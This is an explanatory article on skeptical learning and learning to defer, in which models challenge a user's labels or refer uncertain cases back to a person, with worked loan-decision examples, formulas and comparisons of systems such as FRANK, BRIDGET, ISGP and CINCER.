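# Machine learning models that question their users' decisions and their own

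## What does it mean for a model to be skeptical of its user, or of itself?

Skeptical learning is a machine learning method in which a model learns from a person's decisions and prompts the person to reconsider any that it calculates are probably wrong. Researchers at the University of Trento introduced it in 2019 to correct mistaken answers that students had given to a smartphone app. Other researchers have since applied it to decisions about credit, criminal justice and promotion. They have also combined it with the reverse arrangement, in which the model decides and refers a case to the person when its own answer appears unreliable. This work is part of hybrid decision-making, a field that studies tasks shared by people and models.

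### Two ways to share a decision

Suppose a loan officer labels each application "grant" or "refuse". For each one, a model computes its own label from the data on file (income, debts, years in the job) without showing it to her. Usually the two labels match and nothing happens. On one application, she enters "refuse", but the model's calculation strongly favors "grant". She then sees a message asking whether she wants to change her decision. If she asks for a reason, the program shows her, for example, three similar applicants to whom she gave loans last month. She may notice that she misread a figure and change the label, or she may keep it because she knows something that the data leave out. Either way, her answer stands, and the model trains on it before the next application arrives.

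Some months later the model's labels agree with the officer's nearly every time, and she lets it label the applications while she does other work. Then a beekeeper applies, with income in only four months of the year. The model's support for its own label is weak, so the program returns the case to the officer, who decides it. The program also occasionally sends her applications picked at random, so that she checks some of the labels it didn't flag.

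The officer is invented, but the procedure comes from BRIDGET, a design that Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024) present in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*. In the first arrangement, which they call human-in-command, the person decides and the model may object. In the second, machine-in-command, the model decides and may call the person back. In a challenge, the model asks the user to reconsider a decision, usually suggesting another label. In a call-back, the model hands a case to the user, either because its own answer looks unreliable or as a random check. In both arrangements, "skeptical" means that a number has crossed a threshold. For challenges, this number is the skepticality score, which weighs the model's label against the user's.

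When the human is in command, the officer reviews every application, so a bad model can at worst interrupt her needlessly or persuade her to change a sound decision. When the machine is in command, she sees only the cases it sends her, so no one sees a confident mistake unless a random check catches it. BRIDGET limits the damage in one respect by training the model in this phase only on cases for which it calls the user back, so it never learns from its own unreviewed labels.

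### Confidence, ignorance and error

Granting or refusing loans is a classification task, in which cases are sorted into a fixed set of classes. A label is the name of the class that a person or model assigns to a case. If there are only two labels and the officer and the model disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, but with a dozen labels both can be wrong, or their two labels may not conflict. An early version of skeptical learning, which recorded how students travelled, did not treat "bus" and "vehicle" as conflicting, because every bus is a vehicle.

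A model's confidence in a label is the probability it assigns to that label. The model is well calibrated if those probabilities match the outcomes, so about 80% of the labels to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, a 2026 survey by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, points out that standard training rewards a model for predicting and gives it no option to abstain, which tends to produce false high confidence. An overconfident skeptical model challenges its user too often and asks too few questions. *Help the machine to help you* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) describes this fault in the original version of the method, which pooled the votes of many decision trees and tended either to skip questions about new and informative cases or to contradict the user continually, whatever the user's past record.

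A model can also be highly confident about a case unlike any it has seen. It might give 95% to "refuse" for the beekeeper because his bank statements resemble those of people out of work, although it has seen no data on beekeepers. This kind of doubt is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from having seen too little relevant data, and more data would reduce it. Mazzoni and colleagues distinguish it from the model's confidence in a particular label and treat it as the proper basis for skepticism. Few types of model report it directly, so most skeptical learners estimate it from how often each party's past proposals became the final decision.

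When a loan officer decides on an application, nobody knows whether the applicant will repay. If she approves the loan, repayments will show this years later, but if she refuses it, nobody will ever find out. Skeptical learning therefore treats the user's final decision as the correct answer. The model learns what this officer usually does, so a challenge means that she has departed from her own practice. This is useful if she is competent but sometimes tired. But if she has always turned down a class of sound applicants, the model will learn to do the same, and it may well challenge her when she finally approves one.

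An outside observer who knows the right answers can divide challenges into true ones, which question wrong decisions, and false ones, which question right decisions. The main measure of success is joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct after both person and model have contributed. Suppose the officer decides 100 applications and gets 90 right, and the model challenges twelve of her decisions, six wrong and six right. Joint accuracy stays at 90% if she dismisses every challenge, and also if she accepts every one, because she then corrects six mistakes and makes six new ones. She improves only by telling true challenges from false ones. If she accepts five of the true challenges and one of the false, joint accuracy rises to 94%. The model doesn't challenge her other four mistakes, either because it made the same mistake or because its score fell short of the threshold.

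Following a model when it is wrong is over-reliance, and ignoring it when it is right is under-reliance. An officer over-relies by accepting a mistaken challenge from the machine, or by approving whatever it decides once it is in command. Much of this behaviour comes from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Punzi and colleagues review evidence of the opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", in which each mistake that people notice makes them more likely to reject the machine's next answer. This aversion appears whether or not the machine performs well. A model that contradicts its user risks provoking both reactions.

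### From phone diaries to loan decisions

The method began with *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (Zeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), in which students reported on their own behaviour through a phone app so that a model could learn to recognise the same behaviour from the phone's sensors. Wrong labels make such a model less accurate, and people who must answer the same questions all day get careless, misread the question or give the answer that sounds best. Mistakes were pervasive, and users differed so much that the researchers ruled out a single remedy for everyone. Their system compared each answer with what it inferred from sensor data and general knowledge. It kept one measure of confidence for itself and another for the user, and used both when its inference contradicted the user's answer.

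*Skeptical Learning* (Zhang, Zeni and colleagues, 2022) describes the mature version of the algorithm, which runs in three modes. In training mode, it asks for labels and accepts them all, starting with full confidence in the user and none in itself. In refining mode, it still asks for every label but challenges those that conflict with a prediction in which it has enough confidence. In what the paper calls regime mode, it labels cases on its own and asks the user only about the doubtful ones. The algorithm thus combined skepticism toward the user with skepticism toward itself two years before BRIDGET put the two in a common framework.

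Zhang and colleagues generously assume that the user cooperates and that the second answer, given after a challenge, is true. This is reasonable for a phone diary, where, as Bontempelli and colleagues argue, users are the best judges of their own context. They give the example of a student and a professor in the same room, one listening and the other speaking. But a loan officer has no such direct knowledge of whether an applicant will repay.

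FRANK extended this approach to decisions about other people. The system appeared at a conference in 2024, and Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025) describe it in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*. They tested it with simulated users on data about credit, reoffending and promotion. FRANK still challenges its user, but adds explanations, rules from the user's supervisor and checks for discrimination. These checks matter because, as described above, a model that only learns to copy its user will also copy the user's prejudices.

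FRANK's designers suggested that the trained model could later serve in a learning-to-defer system, where a model learns which cases to answer and which to pass to a person. BRIDGET follows up that suggestion. Its main additions to the older regime mode are random checks and a way to return control to the user. The 2022 algorithm never leaves regime mode once it gets there, whereas BRIDGET alerts the user when the model's reliability drops, and she can take command again. BRIDGET is still only a design, and the 2024 publication reports no experiments and leaves the comparison with existing learning-to-defer systems for later.

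### Models that abstain and models that learn alongside a person

Skeptical learning and learning to defer come from separate lines of research, but the survey by Punzi and colleagues offers a way to compare them. It sorts hybrid systems by how closely person and machine work together. Its running example is a dermatologist who screens moles for melanoma. Under human oversight, the loosest form, the model labels the picture and the dermatologist accepts or overrides the label. In learning to abstain, a routing rule sends each picture to either the model or the dermatologist, and only the recipient answers. In learning together, the model shows its hypothesis and its reasons, the dermatologist corrects them, and the model adjusts, so that each influences the other over many cases.

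BRIDGET's designers, working from an earlier version of the survey, *AI, Meet Human* (2024), named skeptical learning as a leading example of learning together and learning to defer as its counterpart under learning to abstain. A challenge requires two answers to the same case, but a router gives each case to only one party. An abstaining model can doubt itself but cannot object to a person's decision.

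Skeptical learning and learning to defer also make different assumptions, as Mazzoni and colleagues describe them. Skeptical learning assumes an expert who is always in charge but sometimes gets confused, and the model keeps learning from that expert's decisions. Learning to defer assumes that some cases suit the machine and others the person, penalizes each question to the person, and trains once on a fixed dataset. BRIDGET skips that separate training on the grounds that the model has become a good approximation of its user by the time of the handover. This saves effort but makes deferral less useful, because deferral helps most when the person and the machine make different mistakes, and a model that closely copies the loan officer will tend to repeat her mistakes.

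The survey reserves the term "learning together" for systems in which both sides reveal their reasoning. The phone app fits this definition only loosely, since it sent a question and received a place name. FRANK and BRIDGET come closer because their users can ask for the reasons behind a challenge. BRIDGET's users can also tell the model that it reached the right label for the wrong reason.

### Neither an adviser nor a veto

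Most decision aids give their recommendation before the user decides. The model displays "grant, 87%" and the officer then makes up her mind, which is roughly what the survey means by human oversight. When the human is in command, a skeptical model waits until she has decided, and then usually raises no objection. Her first judgement is therefore independent of the model's, so the program can compare the two and track how well each performs. Clinical safety nets similarly monitor a clinician's decisions and interrupt only when something looks wrong. When the machine is in command, the difference between a skeptical model and an ordinary decision aid can disappear. When the 2022 algorithm asks about a doubtful case in regime mode, it includes its tentative label in the question, so the user again sees the model's answer before deciding.

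The officer can reject a model's challenge and keep her decision, but she cannot override a veto. (The papers on FRANK and BRIDGET instead use "veto power" for the user's right to turn the model down.) FRANK uses both. Before considering a challenge, it checks whether a supervisor's rule covers the case. If one does, the rule's label becomes the decision, whatever the user chose. FRANK's check on individual fairness falls between a challenge and a veto. If the officer treats an applicant differently from an earlier one who was identical except for, say, sex, she must change one of the two decisions.

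Mazzoni and colleagues warn that compulsory rules should cover only narrow and clear-cut cases, and their tests with FRANK support this. On the reoffending data, they tried a rule that gave one fixed label to every defendant with a prior offence. A simulated expert who was always right fell to 65% accuracy under that rule, which it could not refuse. Being able to refuse protects only users who do so, however. When the same expert worked with a plain skeptical learner that challenged at a low threshold, it kept a perfect score by refusing every challenge but dropped to 52% by accepting them all.

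## How does a model decide that the user is probably wrong?

All versions of skeptical learning follow roughly the loop that the loan officer went through, and they differ mainly in the test they apply when the two labels conflict. FRANK's loop is the easiest to follow because the user labels every case. Without its supervisor's rules and fairness checks, it runs as follows:

1. The user labels a case, and the model labels it independently.
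2. If the labels match, hers becomes final. If they differ, the program computes the skepticality score.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program challenges her, and she keeps her label or changes it. Otherwise hers becomes final.
4. The model trains on the final label, and the program updates the track records of both parties.

At step 3 of the phone app, a challenged student could also give a third answer. Zhang and colleagues expected people with hazy memories to give a vaguer one, such as "in a vehicle" instead of "train". The timing of challenges also varies. In their 2025 field study, Bontempelli and colleagues sent each day's challenges together at seven in the evening, because sending each one immediately can interrupt people all day.

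### The skepticality score

In *Personal Context Recognition via Skeptical Learning* (2019), a short early account of the method, Wanyi Zhang treats the user and the machine as two channels that each give a fallible view of the world. The program therefore needs a measure of reliability for both. In FRANK, Mazzoni and colleagues combine these measures with the model's probabilities:

score = (model's confidence in its own label × model's track record on that label) − (model's confidence in the user's label × user's track record on that label)

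Suppose the loan officer enters "refuse" and the model gives "grant" a probability of 0.8 and "refuse" 0.2. In the past, 90% of the model's "grant" labels became the final decision, as did 95% of the officer's "refuse" labels. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.53. This exceeds the threshold of 0.05 that FRANK's designers set, so the program challenges her. If a new model gave the same probabilities but only 10% of its "grant" labels had become the final decision, the score would be 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = −0.11, and the program would not challenge her.

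Both probabilities come from the model, so the calculation doesn't include the officer's own certainty. It does include her track record, but that has little effect here because the formula multiplies it by 0.2. The score would be 0.52 if every "refuse" she ever entered had stood and 0.62 if only half had, and she would get the challenge in either case.

The model's track record matters much more. With two labels, their probabilities add up to one, so the formula gives the lowest confidence at which the model can challenge the user. The table assumes a threshold of 0.05 and a user whose track record is 0.95.

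| Model's track record on its label | Confidence it needs to challenge |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 54% |

A model choosing between two labels always has at least 50% confidence in its choice, so once its track record reaches 0.9, nearly every disagreement scores high enough to trigger a challenge. FRANK's designers chose the low threshold to make the system question users more often. On the credit data, one of their simulated users disagreed with the model in about 23 of every 100 cases, and FRANK challenged more than 22 of those 23.

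Like FRANK, the original algorithm by Zhang and colleagues multiplies the model's confidence in its label by its track record, but it compares the result with the user's track record times a threshold, θ. In the loan example, 0.72 exceeds 0.95 × θ for any θ below about 0.76. This test leaves out the probability the model gives the user's answer, which matters when there are more than two labels. Suppose a student answers "bus" and the model gives "train" a probability of 0.5. The original test gives the same result whether the model gives "bus" 0.45 or 0.01. If the model's track record is 0.9 and the student's is 0.95, FRANK's score is 0.02 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so FRANK's test leads to a challenge only in the second.

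Zhang and colleagues also had to compare labels of different kinds. Their predictor is a tree of small classifiers, each choosing among a few neighboring labels, so its probability for "train" is not comparable with its probability for "on foot". The program moves up the tree from "train" to "in a vehicle", which is a direct alternative to "on foot", and compares those two instead. If one label includes the other, they don't conflict, and the program keeps the more general one.

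### Counting a track record

FRANK keeps a separate track record for each party and each label. The officer's record on "refuse" is the share of her "refuse" decisions that became final. If she entered "refuse" 40 times and 38 of those decisions became final, her record is 0.95. If the model proposed "grant" 50 times and 45 of those cases ended as "grant", its record is 0.9.

The formula printed in the BRIDGET paper instead divides by the number of all past cases, whatever their label. After 200 cases, the officer's record on "refuse" would be 38/200, or 0.19, and the model's on "grant" would be 45/200, or 0.225. The loan example would still lead to a challenge at a threshold of 0.05, with a score of 0.14. But this formula produces very low records on rare labels. In the promotion data that FRANK's designers used, only 8% of employees belonged to the positive class. Even a model that was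 always right about them could not have a record above 0.08 on that label, while a user's record on the other label could reach 0.92. Against such a user, a model with 90% confidence would score 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.92 = −0.02, so it could not question a missed promotion. Mazzoni and colleagues describe the ratio in words much as they did for FRANK, so the printed divisor may be a slip. FRANK's version is the better choice for anyone building the system.

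Before there are any decisions to count, both FRANK and the original algorithm set the user's track record to 1 and the model's to 0. The first half of the score is then zero, so the score can't be positive and the model can't challenge the user. This is sensible, because a model that has been trained on only three loan applications shouldn't correct a loan officer. But this protection may not last long. If FRANK's formula is taken literally, the ratio jumps from 0 to 1 the first time the model proposes "grant" and the officer agrees, because the model's record is then one out of one.

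Designers have therefore added other safeguards. FRANK's model was trained on a few hundred labeled records before it started working with simulated users. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stays in training mode until it would have been confident enough to contradict the user in a large enough share of past cases. In the 2025 field study, the program accepted every answer for the first week.

A plain track record also counts old decisions as much as recent ones. Mistakes from a model's first month still lower its score years later, and a user who has become careless still benefits from her earlier careful decisions. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over a window of recent predictions. BRIDGET's designers proposed using fading empirical accuracy for both the model and the user. Each past decision counts for less as it gets older, but they didn't say how quickly the weights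 should fall.

*Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) gives a formula for a model's track record. Its system, iRAG, uses a large language model to answer customer-support tickets by looking up earlier human decisions. Each time iRAG can compare the model's answer with the final human one, it records 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. The track record is the weighted average of these results. The newest result has weight 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1.

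A model that got its first five cases wrong and its next five right has a plain track record of 0.5. With λ at 0.8, its fading record is 0.75, which better reflects how it performs now. But at that λ, the weights add up to only about five cases' worth of evidence, so one unlucky mismatch lowers a perfect record to about 0.8. Mazzoni and Failla set λ to 0.99861 in their tests, so a result lost half its weight only after about 500 further comparisons.

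iRAG departs from the earlier systems in another way, because its answers are free text and there is no fixed list of labels to keep records on. A second call to a language model judges whether the proposed answer covers the human one, and iRAG keeps a single record for the model and none for the user. It also drops the skepticality score. Once the record rises above 0.70 over about 30 comparisons, iRAG shows the user every disagreement in which the model has an answer to offer, and it goes silent again if the record falls below 0.55.

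### A model that measures its own ignorance

Track records are only a rough substitute for epistemic uncertainty, because they measure how well a model has done on a label overall. A model's good record on "refuse" still counts in its favor in the beekeeper's case, even if the model has seen few cases like it.

The first skeptical learners made this worse by combining decision trees into a random forest. Each tree sorts cases into boxes by asking questions such as "Is monthly income above €4,000?" A label's probability is its share of the training examples in the box, so every case in a box gets the same probabilities. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) explains that the boxes at the edge of the training data extend outward without limit. If the highest income in the data is €10,000, an applicant with €10,000 and one with €10 million can land in the same box and get the same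 95% probability.

*Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2020) replaces the forest with Gaussian processes, in a method called ISGP. A Gaussian process represents a range of functions that could fit the data. For each new case, it gives the mean of those functions' values and a standard deviation that measures how much the values differ. They differ more for cases farther from the training examples. ISGP has one Gaussian process for each label. The mean for "grant" is close to 1 where similar past cases ended in "grant" and close to 0 where they didn't. ISGP predicts the label with the highest mean. The standard deviation is the same for every label because it depends on where the past cases lie, not on their labels.

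ISGP doesn't assume that the user labels everything, so it first decides whether to ask her. Write m for the mean of the predicted label and s for the standard deviation. Then

probability of requesting a label = 1 − Φ(m / s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The program draws a random number and asks with that probability. For a routine applicant, with m at 0.9 and s at 0.3, it asks about once in 700 cases. For the beekeeper, with m at 0.1 and s at 1, it asks 46% of the time. The chance rises toward one half as cases get stranger, because the mean falls toward zero while the standard deviation grows.

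If the program asks and her label matches the prediction, the matter ends there. If it doesn't, ISGP uses a second formula, in which u is the mean of the user's label:

probability of challenging = Φ((m − u) / s)

Suppose the model has data on many similar applicants, and m is 0.7, u is 0.2 and s is 0.25. The difference between m and u is two standard deviations, so the program challenges her 98% of the time. For the beekeeper, m might be 0.1, u 0.05 and s 1. The difference is then 0.05 standard deviations, so the program challenges her 52% of the time.

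This second probability is never below one half. The model predicts the label with the highest mean, so m − u is never negative, and Φ is at least one half for any value of zero or more. So however little data ISGP has seen, it challenges at least half of the disagreements that arise after it requests a label. By contrast, a new model using FRANK's score doesn't challenge the user at first.

Far from its training data, ISGP challenges about half of the answers that conflict with its predictions, which seems odd for a method meant to stop overconfident models from pestering people. However, the first formula also limits how often ISGP queries the user in these cases to about half the time, so roughly a quarter of potential disagreements lead to a challenge. Each confirmed answer also becomes a training example, which makes further challenges about similar cases less likely. But the formula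 has no separate term for the user's reliability, so someone who is always right about unusual cases will still face challenges on about half of her first conflicting answers in each new area. The 2025 field study, which also used Gaussian processes, avoided this problem when it would have been worst by making no challenges in the first week. As Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge, this means the model may learn from wrong answers during that week.

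The designers chose random draws over a fixed threshold so that ISGP wouldn't rely too heavily on its own model, especially in the first rounds. With no threshold to choose, they need to set only a measure of similarity between cases and an allowance for noise, whereas the original algorithm had several settings that were hard to choose before the data arrived. The drawback is that ISGP may challenge a user's decision on one application but not on an identical one.

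The formula also assumes that the Gaussian processes for different labels are independent, an assumption Bontempelli and colleagues call "admittedly strong". The difference between two independent values with standard deviation s has a larger standard deviation, about 1.4 × s. Using that figure would lower the 98% in the example to 92%, but the floor of one half would stay. ISGP must also store every past example, which its designers consider manageable for weeks or months of use but not for a lifetime.

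### The margin, and a second look at old labels

A simpler test uses neither track records nor standard deviations. It takes the model's probability for its own label and subtracts its probability for the user's label. *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (Teso and Vergari, 2022) describes this margin as the most common measure of suspicion. In the loan example the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is what FRANK's score would be if the model and the user both had perfect track records.

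The margin works with any model that produces probabilities, including neural networks, and needs no history. But it is only as reliable as those probabilities. A badly calibrated new model can reach a margin of 0.6 as easily as a well-calibrated older one, because the margin doesn't account for a model's track record. Teso and Vergari add that the margin can be hard to compute when one case needs many related labels. Twenty yes-or-no labels have over a million possible combinations, and finding the most probable one is intractable for probabilistic models in general. They propose a class of models that can do this in time proportional to the model's size.

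*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) uses the margin in a system called CINCER, which was built to fix a fault in earlier skeptical learners. Those learners check each label only once, when it arrives, so a wrong label they miss stays in the training data permanently. When the margin exceeds a threshold, CINCER shows the user her new label next to a past example that conflicts with it, and she can correct either or both.

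Suppose the officer refuses an applicant and the model predicts "grant". CINCER might show her a similar application from March, recorded as granted. If that record is correct, her new decision is probably the mistake. But she may remember refusing the March applicant and clicking the wrong button. In that case, she keeps today's "refuse" and corrects the March record. An ordinary skeptical learner would have accepted her refusal and kept training on the false March record.

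The program has to choose which of thousands of past examples to show the officer. Ideally, it would delete each one in turn, retrain the model and measure how much more probable the officer's new label became. If deleting the March record raised the probability of "refuse" from 0.20 to 0.35, and deleting any other record raised it less, the program would show the March record. Retraining thousands of times between two loan applications would take too long, so CINCER estimates the effect of each deletion with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the model's training error.

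The standard calculation gave unstable results, partly because training usually stops before a neural network reaches a minimum of the error, and wrong labels further distort the curvature. Teso and colleagues replaced the matrix in that calculation with a more stable one, the Fisher information matrix, and computed it only for the network's last layer. They also limited the search to past examples whose recorded label matches the model's prediction. Without that limit, the program could pick an example that strongly affected the model but didn't help the user see why it mattered. Even with the limit, the most influential example may be an outlier that looks nothing like the current case, and they suggest filtering for similarity if this confuses people.

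The threshold sets how often CINCER interrupts the user. Teso and colleagues say it should depend on how much a question burdens the user compared with how much harm a wrong label does, and that a paid annotator can reasonably be asked more questions. They used 0.2 in their tests. With two labels, this means the model challenges the user once its confidence reaches 60%. In those tests, CINCER corrected between 33% and 80% more examples than versions that left old labels alone or deleted them.

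### Learning the user's mistakes

Mazzoni and Failla write that all variants of skeptical learning suffer from early-decision bias, meaning that the user's first decisions, including the wrong ones, shape the model. This happens because the program accepts every decision at the start.

Suppose the officer misreads the bank's policy in her first month and refuses everyone who has been self-employed for less than five years, when the policy requires only two. The model learns to refuse them too. Its labels match hers, so it never challenges these decisions, and each match improves the model's track record on "refuse". Teso and colleagues point out that wrong labels in the training data make a model more likely to trust new mistakes of the same kind.

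Then the officer rereads the policy and grants a loan to someone who has been self-employed for three years. The model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.85. The model's track record on "refuse" is 0.9 and the officer's on "grant" is 0.95, so the score is 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.62. Challenging her correction therefore scores higher than the challenge in the first example, which scored 0.53 and might have caught a mistake. The score does not distinguish the two situations.

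She can reject the challenge, and each rejection lowers the model's track record on "refuse". The challenges stop once the score drops below 0.05. If the plain record rests on 50 past proposals, of which 45 stood, and the other numbers stay fixed, that takes 149 rejections. With a fading record and λ at 0.9, it takes 14. These figures leave out retraining, which should lower the model's confidence sooner. They also leave out the ordinary refusals in between, where her decision still matches the model's proposal. Those raise the record again, because it covers every "refuse" and not just those for the self-employed. Fading reduces the weight of the first month's decisions in the track record, but leaves them unchanged in the training data.

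CINCER addresses the problem more directly, since it could show her one of the loans she wrongly refused and let her correct it. But it does so only after she has noticed her mistake and acted differently, because until then there is no conflict to show. It also handles only one past example at a time, and Teso and colleagues leave groups of related wrong labels to future work.

Mazzoni and Failla instead try to make the early decisions right. In their simulation, iRAG only observes during the first quarter of the year, while an expert who never makes mistakes answers all 500 tickets. The same expert also answers the first 100 tickets of each later quarter, so iRAG regularly gets new, reliable decisions. This works if such an expert exists, but they haven't yet tested what happens when the expert makes mistakes.

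ISGP, like the original skeptical learning algorithm, never questions the user's second answer, because its designers attributed most errors to passing inattention. Such errors are scattered, so a model that learns from the majority of the user's decisions can pick out the exceptions. But a misunderstanding or a prejudice produces the same wrong label every time, so the model treats it as a rule. Bad faith is even harder to handle, and Teso and colleagues warn that CINCER could give a malicious annotator finer control over the training data. They consider this unlikely in a personal assistant, whose user benefits from good predictions.

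The track record can't reveal consistent mistakes either, since the officer and the model both have perfect records on applicants whom both wrongly refuse. It also gives an advantage to officers who reject challenges. Under FRANK's skeptical check, the officer's label becomes final unless she accepts a challenge, so a colleague who makes just as many mistakes but rejects every challenge keeps a track record of 1. The officer who admits her mistakes gets a lower record, and the score then gives her next decision slightly less weight.

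## How does a model decide to doubt itself and call the user back?

Once the loan officer puts the machine in command, she no longer labels every application, so the program has to decide whether to call her back without being able to compare her label with the model's.

### Confidence thresholds

Under the simplest rule, the model labels every case for which its confidence reaches a set threshold and passes the rest to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The share of cases that the model labels is called its coverage. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and if the model's more confident labels are more often correct, it also lowers the error rate on the cases that the model labels.

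Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built such a rule for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photographs contain no animal, and the model had to filter those out. It scored each photograph from 0 (empty) to 1 (animal), and the program referred those that scored between two cut-offs to a person. The researchers tried every pair of cut-offs on a grid, looking for the pair that gave the highest joint accuracy for person and model while keeping referrals rare.

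The researchers chose to have the model refer about 1% of photographs to people. In a test set of about 150,000, it referred 1,297. The model was right about 97.8% of the photographs it kept, but only 57.7% of those it referred. The researchers estimated that people would need at most about 3 hours a month to review the referred photographs, compared with 302 hours to review all of them.

### Comparing the model with the person

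Learning to defer, unlike a confidence threshold, takes into account whether the person would do any better than the model. The program passes a case to the person when the model's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank €1,000 on average, and the officer's time costs €50 per application. If the model decides, the bank's expected loss is €1,000 times the model's chance of being wrong. If the officer decides, it is €1,000 times her chance of being wrong, plus €50.

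| Applicant | Model's confidence | Officer's chance of being right | Loss if the model decides | Loss if the officer decides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper | 70% | 85% | €300 | €200 | Officer |
| Currency trader | 70% | 72% | €300 | €330 | Model |
| Local baker | 90% | 99% | €100 | €60 | Officer |

With a confidence threshold of 80%, the model would send her the beekeeper and the currency trader and keep the baker, which is wrong for two of the three. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferring in the same way, as a multiple of the expert's error plus a fixed amount for consulting the expert.

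The rule requires the officer's accuracy on this kind of case, not her overall accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a program with three simulated experts who were right about 44%, 44% and 43% of the time, but each was knowledgeable about a different set of four labels out of ten. Their overall accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one to another. The program learned to send images to the more suitable expert, and the experts it consulted were right much more often than those consulted by a baseline method.

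To make these estimates, a program needs past cases with both the expert's decision and the right answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train a classifier and a deferral rule together from such data. The method adds a "defer" label to the model's list. For each training case, training raises the score of the correct label. If the expert got that case right, it also raises the score of "defer".

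In the long run, each label's score becomes proportional to its probability, and the score of "defer" becomes proportional to the expert's chance of being right. For the beekeeper, "refuse" has a probability of 0.70, "grant" has 0.30, and the officer is right 85% of the time. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.85, gives scores of 0.38 for "refuse", 0.16 for "grant" and 0.46 for "defer". "Defer" has the highest score, so the model sends the case to the officer. This version adds no penalty for asking, so it would also send her the currency trader's case.

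Experts' decisions are expensive to collect, so *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trained a single model to predict whether a given expert would be right, from a few of that expert's past answers and the correct ones. The model then filled in the experts' missing answers for the rest of the training data. In the hardest test, it had only 20 labeled examples per expert. With more examples, deferral worked almost as well as it would with full records. But the experts were artificial. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes and always wrong on the other two, a pattern much easier to learn from 20 answers than a real loan officer's mixture of knowledge and habit.

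### BRIDGET's belief score

A bank rarely has the correct answers this training requires. Skeptical learning uses the officer's final decision instead, so her expected loss is zero by definition and the deferral rule becomes a confidence threshold again. If each question costs €50 and each mistake costs €1,000, the program should call her whenever the model's confidence is below 95%.

BRIDGET uses a threshold of this kind, but lowers the model's confidence to reflect its past performance. Mazzoni and colleagues call the result the model's belief:

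belief = model's confidence in its label × model's fading track record on that label

This is the first half of the skepticality score. The user sets a threshold, β, and the program calls her back when belief falls below it. Suppose β is 0.75 and the model's record on "refuse" is 0.9. For the beekeeper, belief is 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the case goes to the officer. For a routine refusal with a confidence of 0.95, belief is about 0.86, so the program can keep the model's label.

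Belief can never exceed the track record. If the record on "refuse" drops to 0.7, the program returns every application the model would refuse, even with 100% confidence. The previous section suggested that the divisor in the printed formula might be a slip, and this limit makes it even more damaging here. If the program divides by all past cases, the records on "grant" and "refuse" add up to at most 1. At least one of them is then 0.5 or lower, and with β at 0.75 the model could never settle a case with that label.

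### Random checks

To prevent over-reliance, BRIDGET also calls the user back in some cases where belief is high. For each high-belief case, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below β, the model's label stands. Otherwise, the user decides, which happens with probability 1 − β.

A cautious user would choose a high β, which would, oddly, lead to fewer random checks. Suppose that out of 1,000 applications, the belief is below 0.6 for 100 and above 0.95 for 900. With β at 0.6, the officer sees the 100 doubtful cases and about 360 of the others. With β at 0.95, she sees the same 100 and only about 45 of the others. The stricter setting cuts her share of the decisions from 46% to about 15%.

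The published pseudocode suggests a different rule, because it passes the belief to the random check. If the program compared the random number with belief, it would check a label with a belief of 0.8 about 20% of the time and one with a belief of 0.97 about 3% of the time. That would be more sensible, though the program would still check the most confident mistakes least often. A separate setting for the rate of checks would remove the conflict.

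The checks also affect the track record. When the machine is in command, BRIDGET updates the record only after a call-back, so doubtful cases are overrepresented. Suppose β is 0.9 and 10 out of every 100 cases fall below it. The officer agrees with the model on 6 of those 10 and would agree on 95% of the other 90, 9 of which she checks at random. The model matches her about 92% of the time overall, but its record tends toward 77%. Since that is below β, the program would start returning every case to her. Counting each random check ten times, because it represents ten cases, would bring the record back to 92%.

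### What to tell the user

When BRIDGET calls the user back because the model's belief is low, it can show her a few real or invented cases on which the model was similarly unsure. At a random check, the user can ask for an explanation of the model's label. Mazzoni and colleagues don't say whether she should see that label before she decides.

Bondi and colleagues tested whether this matters. They showed 198 people 80 photographs that the model had deferred to a person, and asked whether each contained an animal. For a quarter of the photographs, people saw no message. For the others, they saw that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. The researchers picked the photographs so that the model's prediction was right for exactly half.

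People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they saw only that the model had deferred. Seeing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average across the conditions. The harm came from the photographs the model got wrong. On these, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

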